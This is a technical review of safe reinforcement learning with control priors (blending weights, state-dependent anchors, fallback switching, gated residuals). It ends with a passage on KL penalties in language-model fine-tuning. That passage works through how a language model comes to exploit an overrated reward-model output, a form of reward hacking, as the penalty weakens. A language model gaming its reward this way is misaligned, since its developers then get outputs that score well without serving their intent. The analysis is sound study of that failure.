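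Cheng and colleagues derive these bounds by writing the blend's action probabilities as (π_learned + λ·π_prior)/(1+λ), where π stands for each policy's probabilities. This formula describes a controller that takes the learned policy's action with probability 1/(1+λ) and the prior's action otherwise, whereas the algorithm averages the two actions.

The theorem's bounds can fail if the controller averages the two actions instead of picking one at random. Suppose the prior's action is 0, the best action is 1 and λ = 4, and the learned policy proposes the best action. A controller that picks at random takes action 0 in 80% of cases and action 1 in the rest, so its total variation from the best policy is 0.8, which matches the theorem. A controller that averages always takes action 0.2. It never takes the best action, so its total variation from the best policy is 1, which exceeds the theorem's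 maximum. If the learned policy instead proposes 5, the average is 5/5 = 1, which is the best action, so the total variation is 0 and falls below the theorem's minimum of 0.8.

Measuring the distance between actions repairs the result. The blend's distance from the prior is always |u_learned − u_prior|/(1+λ), and the triangle inequality then gives

|u − u_best| ≥ |u_prior − u_best| − |u_learned − u_prior|/(1+λ)

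Tian and colleagues prove this form of the bound. When the learned policy proposes the best action, the remaining distance is exactly λ/(1+λ) of the prior's distance, so the 80% figure is correct in that case.

However, a learned policy can compensate for the prior by exaggerating its proposals. If the algorithm credits each proposal with the reward the blended action earned, the best proposal is (1+λ)·u_best − λ·u_prior. In the example this is 5, which removes the bias. The policy does not compensate if the critic learns the value of executed actions and training moves the policy's proposal towards the highest-valued action. In that case the policy proposes 1, and the blend stays at 0.2. Tian and colleagues train their policy this way, so their method removes the bias only if the prior's weight falls to zero. Cheng and colleagues leave it unclear which case applies to their method. Their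 pseudocode records actions from the blended controller, but their proof of Lemma 1 assumes that the learned policy maximises the blend's reward.

Limiting the proposals prevents full compensation. DDPG usually squashes them into the range from −1 to 1, as Bjorck and colleagues describe. With that limit, the executed action in the example cannot exceed 0.2 under either training method. The table extends the example to other weights.

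| λ | Variance of one update, relative to no prior | Distance left if the policy proposes the best action | Proposal that removes the bias | Highest executed action if proposals stay within ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1/25 | 80% | 5 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1/100 | 90% | 10 | 0.1 |

If the prior is nearly right, the limit may do no harm. With a prior action of 0.5 and a best action of 0.55, the ideal proposal at λ = 4 is 5 × 0.55 − 4 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is within the range. Near the edge of the range, even small errors in the prior can remain. For example, correcting a prior action of 0.9 to a best action of 1 would require a proposal of 1.4, which is outside the range. A policy that cannot reach its ideal proposal will also tend to settle at the end of its range, where Bjorck and colleagues found that learning stalls.

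A network can also learn to compensate for a prior when the two are not averaged. *SHORE* (2026) describes a method for packing items into a bin as they arrive, in which a prior raises the probability of stable placements. The bonus that many training algorithms give for varied actions would push the network to counteract this prior, because the bonus favours a final policy that depends only on predicted reward. The method therefore measures variety relative to the prior, so that the ideal network outputs no longer have to cancel the prior.

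Even in terms of action distance, 80% is not a guaranteed maximum. Cheng and colleagues reason that a policy trained together with the prior should do at least as well as one that ignores it. It should earn at least as much reward, but a higher reward does not always mean a smaller distance from the best action. Suppose the best action is 1, but the reward has a smaller peak at −0.1 and a dip in between. If executed actions are limited to between −0.2 and 0.2, training can settle on −0.1, which is further from the best action than the prior is. This cannot happen if the reward falls steadily with distance from the best action.

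Averaging can also produce an action that neither policy would choose. If the prior steers left around an obstacle with −1 and the learned policy steers right with 1, equal weights give 0, and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Cheng and colleagues assume that the set of actions is convex, so the average of any two permitted actions is also permitted, but it may still be a bad action.

### From actions to reward

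Cheng and colleagues point out that Theorem 1 concerns the policy, not the reward. As with a capped correction, how much it matters to fall short of the best action depends on the task. A blend that executes 0.2 gets the full benefit if any action above 0.15 avoids a collision, but none if only actions above 0.9 do.

Tian and colleagues bound the change in total reward directly. Their bound is proportional to the learned policy's share, so a small share limits how much reward a bad learned policy can lose. But the bound can be very loose. For example, a system might have 100 states, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, and constants of 1 for how sharply the reward and the next state depend on the action. If the two policies' actions differ by 1, the bound at λ = 4 is 200,000. Total discounted rewards in this system cannot differ by more than 200, so the bound is uninformative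 here.

### The stability region

For stability, Cheng and colleagues treat the learned policy as a disturbance that the prior must withstand. Their prior is an H∞ controller, a feedback controller that engineers design to limit the effect of the worst possible disturbance. They approximate the known part of the system by a linear model around the target state, s = 0, and write the true system as

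ṡ = A·s + B·u + d

Here ṡ is the rate of change of the state, A and B come from the linear model, and d is the model's error. Let e = u_learned − u_prior. The blend executes u_prior + e/(1+λ), so the system behaves as if the prior were in control and an outside disturbance of e/(1+λ) were added to its action.

Designing the controller also produces a matrix P, which gives a Lyapunov function V = sᵀPs. With a perfect model and the prior alone, V falls at a rate of at least m·|s|², where m is larger for a more robust prior. Model error and the learned policy can push V up, but their effect grows only in proportion to |s|. If d never exceeds d_max and e never exceeds e_max, then

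rate of change of V ≤ −m·|s|² + 2|s|·(‖P‖·d_max + ‖PB‖·e_max/(1+λ))

The double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Far from the target, the squared term is larger than the other one, so V must fall. This is the case whenever |s| is greater than

R = (2/m)·(‖P‖·d_max + ‖PB‖·e_max/(1+λ))

For example, if a system's radius is R = 0.1 + 1/(1+λ), where λ is the weight on the prior, then R is 1.1 when the learned policy acts alone (λ = 0), 0.3 at λ = 4 and 0.2 at λ = 9. The 0.1 comes from model error and remains however large λ is.

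The result depends on three assumptions:

- **The prior stabilises the system throughout the relevant region.** If it does so only within 0.25 of the target, a radius of 0.3 guarantees nothing. The radius itself fits only if λ is at least 5.7.
- **Model error has a known bound.** This is hard to justify, because d consists of what the engineer left out of the model.
- **The learned policy's deviation from the prior has a bound.** Exploration noise drawn from a bell curve has no maximum, so the designer has to clip the proposals.

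An adaptive weight weakens the guarantee because λ can fall to zero when the critic predicts well, so only the radius of 1.1 holds at all times. Keeping λ at 4 or above would bring the guaranteed radius back to 0.3.

The bound on the learned policy also links stability to bias. In the bias example, removing the bias at λ = 4 required the learned policy to propose an action 5 away from the prior's. The formula R = 0.1 + 1/(1+λ) assumes a maximum deviation of 1. Raising the maximum to 5 makes the radius at λ = 4 equal to 0.1 + 5/5 = 1.1, the same radius that a maximum deviation of 1 gives with no weight on the prior. A designer therefore cannot give the learned policy enough freedom to cancel the prior's mistakes and still keep the small stability region.

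### A gap in the stability proof

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a state inside the ball of radius R can never leave it. This does not follow from their argument, because V can fall while the distance from the target grows. For example, if V = x² + 4y², R = 0.3 and the state moves from (0, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.2), V falls from 0.36 to 0.25, but the distance from the target rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

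The argument does show that the state cannot leave the smallest region of the form V ≤ c that contains the ball. In this example, that region is the ellipse V ≤ 0.36, which extends 0.6 from the target along the x-axis, twice as far as the ball. In general, the ellipse extends further than the ball by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, here √(4/1) = 2.

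The whole ellipse must lie within the region where the three assumptions hold. The starting state must also lie within a level set of V that fits inside that region, since otherwise the state could leave the region while V was still falling. Cheng and colleagues state that every state in the region will converge, which is too strong. With these corrections, the main conclusion holds, and the stable region still shrinks as λ rises. They write in the abstract that blending "approximately preserves" the prior's stability guarantees, which is fair, but the proof supports their claim of "guaranteed dynamic stability" only with these corrections.

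In the thesis, Cheng advises choosing a prior for robustness over performance. Reinforcement learning is good at finding high-performing controllers but bad at finding robust ones, so the prior should supply the robustness that training is unlikely to produce.

### How the predictions fared in experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested several fixed weights and the adaptive weight on three tasks, mainly with DDPG.

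| Task | Control prior | Runs per setting | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a simulated cart | H∞ controller from a linear model with about 60% error in masses and lengths | 6 | Fixed λ near 4; adaptive also did very well |
| Control the fourth of five cars in a line | Accelerates or brakes at fixed rates to keep its distance from both neighbours | 6 | Fixed λ near 5; adaptive also did well |
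| Race a car in the TORCS simulator | Simple linear controllers for acceleration, steering and braking | 5 | Adaptive |

The car-following task used recordings from an 8-mile stretch of public road, which the researchers cut into 10-second episodes. The reward penalised fuel use and getting too close to the neighbouring cars. In TORCS, training rewarded speed along the track and staying near its centre, but the researchers judged the results by lap time.

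The results fit Theorem 1's prediction that variance falls and bias grows as λ rises. With little weight on the prior, rewards were low and varied widely between runs. Moderate weights gave higher rewards than either DDPG or the prior alone, with less variation between runs than DDPG. On the cart-pole task, raising the weight further reduced both variance and reward. In car-following, DDPG did not have enough data to find a good policy without substantial help from the prior. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that heavy weighting may lower the reward in some runs, although learning without the prior was much less reliable.

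The exact factor of 1/(1+λ)² remains untested. Cheng and colleagues measured the variance of the reward across all episodes and runs, but the theorem is about the variance of actions after one update. Their measure also counts improvement during training as variance, so a controller that starts out fairly good and never learns would have very low variance.

The 80% figure was a poor guide to reward. At the best fixed weights, 4 and 5, the theorem allows a bias of 80% to 83% of the prior's distance from the best policy. But DDPG alone did not come close to the best policy in the available training time, so a limit that kept the blend away from that policy did little harm. Cheng and colleagues similarly note that deep reinforcement learning often fails to converge.

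Six runs are also few for comparing variances. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, the ratio between two variances from six runs each has to exceed about 7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Six runs can also miss rare failures. If one run in ten fails, six runs will include no failure 53% of the time. The thesis shows six DDPG runs on the cart-pole task, one of which never improved. The advantage over plain DDPG is probably real because it appeared on all three tasks, but "near 4" is a rough estimate.

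The stability prediction held on the cart-pole task. The largest deviation from the balanced position shrank as λ rose, and the system stayed within the corresponding region throughout training, even though the prior's model had large errors. These results support the predicted direction of the effect but not the exact radius. The theorem does not apply to the other two tasks, whose priors are not H∞ controllers.

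The equivalence in Lemma 1 did not hold during training. When Cheng and colleagues trained a policy with the squared-distance penalty in its objective, it earned less reward than the blend and still varied greatly between runs. Pre-training a policy on the prior led to the same problems. This is probably because a blend includes the prior's action in every state from the first step, even in states the learned policy has never seen, while a penalty changes the action only after training has changed the network. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* that KL penalties offer little safety during training, and they prefer methods in which the prior directly influences the executed actions.

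With PPO and TRPO, the cart-pole and car-following results followed the same pattern as with DDPG. For TORCS, Cheng and colleagues show no results with PPO or TRPO, because neither completed a lap without the prior. Results for the blend would have been especially informative here, because the prior can drive a full lap by itself. A blend weighted heavily toward the prior should manage one too, and lower weights would have shown how much help PPO and TRPO need. All the racing evidence comes from DDPG on one track.

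Cheng and colleagues list as an open question how poor a prior can be and still help learning. Their experiments provide little evidence on this, because the priors for balancing and racing could already do the basic task.

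## Varying the anchor's weight by state, and falling back to it

A single blend weight gives the anchor the same influence everywhere, although a learned policy is usually much better in some situations than in others. Suppose a car has driven a straight road thousands of times and an icy bend once. On the road, the learned policy steers perfectly and the anchor is off by 0.6. On the bend, the anchor is right and the learned policy is off by 1. With λ = 4, the blended steering is off by 0.48 on the road and by 0.2 on the bend. Raising λ reduces the error on the bend but increases it on the road, and lowering λ does the reverse. Giving the learned policy full control on the road and the anchor full control on the bend would remove both errors.

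To do that, a designer needs a signal that distinguishes the two situations while the car is moving. Cheng and colleagues based their adaptive weight on the critic's latest prediction error, which can be small even where the policy is bad. Later methods use predicted reward, uncertainty or predicted cost.

### Learning a weight for each state

Tian and colleagues designed their method, RL-AR, for systems in which even the first failure is unacceptable, such as insulin dosing. Its anchor is a model-predictive controller. At every step, this controller uses an approximate model of the system to find the best sequence of actions over the next 20 to 100 steps, subject to the constraint that the predicted states stay within safe limits. It executes only the first action and then repeats the calculation from the new state. Training goes as follows:

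1. Build the controller from the approximate model.
2. Train a small network to output an anchor's share of at least 0.999 in every state, which corresponds to λ = 999.
3. In each state, average the controller's action and the learned policy's action using that share, and execute the result.
4. Record what happened, along with the controller's action.
5. Update two critics, and move the learned policy towards actions with high predicted reward.
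6. Adjust the share in the recorded states to raise the predicted reward of the blended action, using the lower of the two critics' predictions. Return to step 3.

At the start, the system behaves almost exactly like the controller. If the learned policy's action differs from the controller's by 2, the executed action differs from the controller's by only 0.002. Even at this share, Tian and colleagues' bound on the change in total reward is too loose to help. In the earlier example with 100 states, the bound is 1,000, five times the largest possible difference.

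The bound is also wrong because it uses only the anchor's share in the current state, while total reward depends on the shares in all later states as well. If the anchor has full control now and none at the next step, the bound is zero, although the reward could change a great deal. A correct version would use the largest deviation in any state.

Tian and colleagues also claim that the final policy has no bias, which requires the anchor's share to fall to zero. They argue that the share will do so if the learned policy converges to a unique best action that differs from the anchor's. But the stability region from the previous section then disappears, unless the designer sets a minimum share for the anchor.

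Tian and colleagues counted how many of the first 100 training episodes ended with the system outside its safety limits, and averaged the counts over five runs. CPO and SEditor are safe-learning methods without an anchor, and SAC is the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that RL-AR uses for its learned policy.

| Method | Glucose, insulin only | Glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Pole on a cart |
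|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual policy learning | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| SEditor | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |
| SAC, no anchor | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

CPO and SEditor did badly because they have to experience failures before they can learn to avoid them. Residual policy learning started from the same controller as RL-AR but put no limit on the correction. The controller alone never failed, so RL-AR preserved safety that was already there. It also improved on the controller's performance, and its final reward was about equal to SAC's on the cart and higher on the other three tasks. Zero failures in 500 episodes per task is strong evidence of safety, but even if the episodes were independent, it would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%.

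RL-AR failed when the controller's model of the patient was too inaccurate. Tian and colleagues varied two properties of the simulated patient, the rate at which insulin leaves the blood and the rate at which its effect fades. RL-AR failed only when both were at most three eighths of the model's values. In such a patient, insulin acts for much longer than the controller predicts, so doses can build up. The controller caused all the failures. The system recovered once the learned policy had improved and the anchor's share had dropped, but for a real patient that recovery could come too late.

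### When an overestimate releases the anchor

The share depends on predicted reward, so a wrong prediction can remove the anchor where it is most needed. Suppose that in a rarely visited state the controller's action is worth 10, and the critics predict this correctly. The learned action is worth −50, but both critics predict 15, so step 6 shifts control towards it. Step 5 makes this kind of error more likely because it searches for the action with the highest prediction, which tends to find actions that the critics overrate, and the same critics then determine how much control that action gets.

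Several features of RL-AR reduce the danger. Taking the lower of two predictions removes some overestimates, and the share network's learning rate is 60 times smaller than the learned policy's. Tian and colleagues also argue that rare states have little effect on the share because they contribute few samples. But the training objective doesn't measure how familiar a state is, and because a network generalises between states, lowering the share on the straight road may lower it on the icy bend as well.

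In the reactor and cart tasks, RL-AR's reward fell below the controller's in a few early episodes. Tian and colleagues attribute this to overestimated rewards in poorly learned states. These drops caused no failures, but the controller had a comfortable safety margin in both tasks.

They also compared the state-dependent share with a single learned share on the insulin task. Reward improved more steadily with the state-dependent share, but both shares fell to about zero after a similar number of steps. So on this task, varying the share by state helped during training but gave no lasting protection.

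### Weighting by the learner's uncertainty

Rana and colleagues set the weight from the learned policy's uncertainty instead. Their method, Bayesian controller fusion, represents each policy's output as a bell curve over actions and multiplies the two curves. The result is another bell curve, whose centre is a weighted average of the two centres. The weight is

λ = (variance of the learned policy) / (variance of the anchor)

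To estimate the learned policy's variance, they train ten policies from different random starting points. They add the average variance of the individual policies to the variance between their proposals. Suppose the anchor steers 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the ten policies propose 0.8 on average. If the policies' combined standard deviation is 1, then λ = 4 and the car steers 0.32. If the policies largely agree and their combined standard deviation is 0.1, λ falls to 0.04 and the car steers 0.78.

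Rana and colleagues trained two policies in simulation, one to drive a robot around obstacles and one to move a robot arm while keeping it in postures from which it can easily move in any direction. They then used both policies on real robots without further training.

| Test | Anchor alone | Learned policy alone | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving in new arenas, path efficiency (maximum 1) | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
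| Real office, route 1 | 274 s | collided | 135 s |
| Real office, route 2 | 277 s | collided | 117 s |
| Real arm, success rate | 98.2% | 78.6% | 98.2% |
| Real arm, ease of movement | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.084 |

In the training arenas, fusion and the learned policy both had a path efficiency of 0.96, so keeping the anchor did not reduce efficiency there. The anchor prevented most of the learned policy's failures in unfamiliar places. The two office routes are only two trials, but the first supports the explanation, because the ten policies disagreed strongly and the anchor took over when the robot was in the area where the learned policy had crashed on its own.

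Fusion also improved training. The learned policy's final performance exceeded the anchor's by 116% in driving and 282% in reaching. Residual learning achieved 95% and 110%. Cheng and colleagues' adaptive blend achieved 42% in driving and did not learn the reaching task.

The method is weak at the start of training. New networks tend to output values near zero, so the ten policies agree before they have learned anything, and the formula counts this agreement as confidence. Rana and colleagues found that the policies diverged after a few updates, but on a real machine those first steps could do damage. Giving the controller a fixed high share at the start, as RL-AR does, would avoid the problem.

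Someone also still has to choose the anchor's standard deviation, which is a global setting. In the driving task, values from 0.5 to 1 worked best. With much smaller values, the anchor dominated so much that the policy couldn't learn from its own actions, and with larger ones it gave too little guidance. Fusion also has the same problem as blending when both policies are confident but choose opposed actions.

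### Switching while the anchor can still help

Uncertainty about the current action is also a poor measure of whether the anchor can still prevent an accident. A car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop, so it will hit a wall if the anchor takes over when the wall is 50 metres away. The road up to that point may be familiar to the learned policy, so a weight based on uncertainty could stay low for too long.

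*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that decides when to hand control to a safe prior policy by estimating the cost that would follow the handover. Each episode has a cost budget, for example for collisions. Before each learned action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the system takes that action and then follows the prior. If the total is below the budget, the system executes the action. Otherwise the prior takes over.

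Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. If the estimated further cost is 3, the total is 9, so the system takes the learned action. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11, so the system falls back to the prior.

The estimate comes from a learned model of the system, in practice a group of neural networks that predict what happens next. Where the networks disagree, SOOPER adds a penalty to the predicted cost. An action with a predicted remaining cost of 3 and a penalty of 2 counts as 5 and is not allowed. Once more data has reduced the penalty to 0.5, it counts as 3.5 and is allowed. The learned policy can therefore take more actions as the model improves, and nobody has to adjust a weight.

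Most of the training happens inside the model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely earn more than the prior. When Wendl and colleagues removed this early ending, the policy kept triggering the prior in the cart and race-car tasks and never reached the best safe performance. Training also rewards the policy for visiting places where the model is uncertain, because data from those places can make more actions permissible.

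### What the budget guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. This limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. The theorem also discounts later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% as much as one at the start.

The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve and that the system changes smoothly, with known limits on how sharply. The model's error bars must contain the true behaviour. The prior must also meet the budget under every model that is plausible before training begins, which is probably the hardest condition to check.

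Even under these assumptions, the proof has a gap. Suppose the budget is 10 and a learned action passes the check with an expected total of 9. A gust of wind then either lowers the expected total under the prior to 4 or raises it to 14, with equal probability. If it rises, the prior takes over and the total averages 14. If it falls, the learned policy can keep taking risks until the expected total is just under 10. The overall average is then almost 12, which is over the budget.

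The proof doesn't account for this because it bounds the cost after a handover by the estimate from one step earlier. That estimate averages over good and bad gusts, but handovers mostly follow bad ones. The argument still supports a weaker limit: the budget plus the average amount by which bad luck, in a single step or in the starting position, pushes the prior's expected cost over the budget. For a machine that makes many small decisions per second, this excess is probably small, and the pessimistic estimates may well cover it.

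The weaker limit also requires the prior to stay in control until the end of the episode. The proof assumes this, but the switching rule as Wendl and colleagues write it would return control to the learned policy as soon as the estimate fell. An implementation should therefore explicitly prevent switching back.

SOOPER kept average cost within the budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks, with five runs per task and each average taken over 128 episodes. Among the methods that stayed within the budget, it performed best or roughly tied for best. It also stayed within the budget with random errors of up to 0.25 added to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, although such errors violate the theorem's noise assumption.

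The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled car, which made 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, its reward was roughly double the prior's, and its average cost never exceeded the budget.

The prior also made learning faster. In a navigation task with a small target, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a method that fell back to hand-written braking. Both stayed within the budget, but SOOPER learned faster because its prior could already approach a larger target. Policies that started from scratch had not learned the task after 200 episodes.

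### Gating the correction

Another option is to keep the anchor running all the time and add a learned correction only in some states. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, do this for robot policies that imitate demonstrations. The robot executes the base policy's action alone when that policy's uncertainty is below a threshold, and adds the correction otherwise. They measure uncertainty either by the distance to the nearest state in the demonstrations or by the disagreement among several base policies.

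This gate lets the learner act where the anchor is uncertain, whereas in Bayesian controller fusion the anchor takes over where the learner is uncertain. That makes sense when the anchor is an imitation policy, but nobody knows what a safe action is in the situations its demonstrations did not cover, so the gate improves learning without making the robot safe.

The gate is also temporary, because its threshold shrinks exponentially and the correction eventually applies everywhere. With a decay constant of 200,000 steps, the threshold falls to 37% of its initial value after 200,000 steps and below 1% after a million. When Dodeja and colleagues kept the threshold constant, the robot did not outperform the base policy.

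With the gate, success rates still dipped early in training, but the robot ended up performing better than with an ungated correction. Another method, IBRL, executes either the base policy's action or the learned one, whichever has the higher predicted reward. On a block-lifting task, it reached a similar success rate to the gated method, but its early dip was deeper and it remained less stable. This fits the concern about overestimated rewards in RL-AR, although IBRL and the gated method also differ in other ways.

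Gating by uncertainty fails when the base policy has low uncertainty but chooses the wrong action. In two kitchen tasks, the demonstrations included undirected play, so being close to the data did not mean the base policy would choose the right action. The gated method could not improve on the base policy when it measured uncertainty by distance from the data. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement between several base policies worked better on these tasks.

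Another gate responds to the direction of the correction. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) freezes a trained walking policy and learns a correction while the robot is in use, after a sudden change such as added weight. The gate limits the size of the correction and shrinks any component that opposes the frozen policy's command. If the policy commands 0.3 and the gate reduces opposing corrections to a quarter of their size, a correction of +0.2 gives 0.5, but a correction of −0.2 gives 0.25. The gate also allows larger corrections while performance is poor and reduces them as the robot recovers.

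Jayasinghe and colleagues measured how long a simulated four-legged robot carrying 15% more mass took to regain half of its lost performance. It took 1,950 steps with the frozen policy and 168 with the gated correction. Without the directional rule, the corrected policy took 3,367 steps, longer than the frozen policy alone. In a test with 2.1 times the normal friction, recovery took 3,834 steps with only a size limit on the correction, 448 with the directional rule added, and 189 with the complete gate. With an unrestricted correction, the robot did not recover within 4,500 steps, even when the correction had four times as many features to learn from.

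The directional rule assumes that the frozen policy still pushes the right way. That is reasonable when a motor weakens, because the robot needs more of the same command. But if a change makes the policy push too hard, the rule suppresses the correction the robot needs. Opposing the frozen policy can also help, as it did for Jeon and colleagues' humanoid.

Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the gate never increases opposition to the frozen policy, but not that the robot remains stable. In simulation, the gated robot recovered faster from changes that the frozen policy could survive, but both versions failed after the most severe loss of motor strength. The hardware evidence is weaker. On a robot arm with reduced motor response, average recovery time fell from 498 to 401 steps, with ten trials per condition, a difference about as large as its standard error.

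### Choosing between weighting, gating and switching

Weighting suits tasks where the average of two reasonable actions is also reasonable, which is probably true of insulin doses but not of routes around an obstacle. If the system will meet unfamiliar situations after training, uncertainty is a safer basis for the weight than predicted reward, because the anchor keeps its influence in those situations. If the aim is only to get through training safely, and the anchor is much weaker than the best policy, RL-AR has the advantage that its learned weight on the anchor can fall to zero.

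Switching is the better choice when a mistake takes time to become an accident and the designer can measure the harm. It takes the most preparation, because the designer needs a prior that meets the budget and a model good enough to predict what the prior would do from each new state. Where a bad estimate could kill someone, the prior should also have its own margin, for example by meeting a budget of 5 when the real limit is 10.

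Gating suits an anchor that is mostly right and whose weak spots can be identified. Dodeja and colleagues' gate improves an imitation policy efficiently, but it offers no protection once the threshold reaches zero. Jayasinghe and colleagues' gate suits a machine whose controller must stay frozen, perhaps because a regulator has certified it, but only for changes the controller could withstand on its own.

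## Penalising a language model for diverging from its base model

The robot methods in the previous section run the anchor alongside the learned policy, so that the anchor can share control or take over. Developers of language models usually use the anchor only during training, to calculate a penalty for diverging from it. They then deploy the trained model alone, so the anchor cannot take over if the penalty has failed to preserve some behaviour.

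Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, point out that when a language model chooses a token, the only effect is to add that token to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09. One can therefore also treat the whole response as a single action chosen from an enormous list, which makes the mathematics much simpler.

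### What the penalty was meant to prevent

The penalty was used in music generation before it was adopted for language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network trained on existing melodies, whose own tunes wandered without a theme. Rules of music theory could supply a reward, but no set of rules captures what makes a melody beautiful, and training on the reward alone would overwrite what the network had learned from real music. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the network and penalised KL divergence from it, an idea from KL control, a branch of control theory. Listeners found the resulting melodies more pleasing than the original network's.

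KL divergence includes the learned policy's own log-probabilities as well as the frozen copy's, which favours variety. If the reward depended only on how likely each note was under the frozen copy, the best policy would always play the single highest-scoring note.

In 2019 Jaques and other colleagues applied the method to dialogue. The same year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined it with a reward model. They showed people four continuations of a text, trained the reward model to predict which one people would pick, and then trained a version of GPT-2 to maximise

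reward − β·ln(π(x)/π_ref(x))

After a model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied. It also keeps the policy's text close to the reference model's, which the reward model was mostly trained on, so that the reward model stays valid. Finally, the penalty was part of the task, because people judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

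Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty again in 2020 to train summarisers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for the penalty's aim, which is to prevent reward hacking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind, present in most implementations as of 2026, although some developers now drop it where a rule can check the answers.

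The penalty can be justified even if the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best response. A model trained to write inoffensive text would write the same inoffensive text every time. They call this distribution collapse. Better exploration does not prevent it, because the collapsed policy has the highest average reward.

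### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

For a given prompt, training tries to maximise the average of r(x) − β·ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the responses that the learned policy produces. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(x) = π_ref(x)·e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes three steps, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out compactly:

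1. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β·ln(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β·ln Z.
2. Substitute this into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*), where the last part is the KL divergence of the learned policy from π*.
3. The first term does not depend on the learned policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

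Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the best policy is the posterior. This is easiest to see with the odds between two responses a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

One extra unit of reward multiplies an output's odds by 2.7 when the penalty weight β is 1, and by 7.4 when β is 0.5. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty therefore produces a modest update, while using a very weak one amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth.

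On the Bayesian reading, training can go wrong because the target π* is bad or because training fails to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues saw the second problem on a task with a known reward, where their policies were well short of the optimum after 2 million continuations. Longer training closed most of the gap.

This interpretation can also make the update sound more trustworthy than it is. A statistician who knew that an instrument sometimes gave absurdly high readings would discount them, but the formula weights a response that scores 5 by e^(5/β) whether the response is excellent or the reward model has overrated it.

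Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β. They also say it does not yet explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues. A simple case partly explains this. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy's average reward is σ²/β higher than the reference model's, and its KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ·√(2·KL). However, this result applies to the optimal policy at each β, and a model may not pass through those optima during training.

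### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives an ordinary response with probability 0.90, a good one with probability 0.099, and an exploit with probability 0.001. The reward model scores the ordinary response at 0 and the good one at 1, but wrongly scores the exploit at 5.

| β | Ordinary response | Good response | Exploit | KL divergence (nats) |
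|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 15.2% | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 6.2 |

Lowering β to 1 doubles the probability of the good response but makes the exploit 113 times more likely. At β = 0.5 the model produces the exploit almost every time, and the good response is less common than before training.

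The exploit's rarity in the reference model gives surprisingly little protection, because the calculation uses the logarithm of its probability. The exploit becomes as likely as the ordinary response at β = 5/ln 900, or about 0.74. If its probability in the reference model were a thousand times lower, at one in a million, the two would be equally likely at a β of about 0.36, only about half the previous value.

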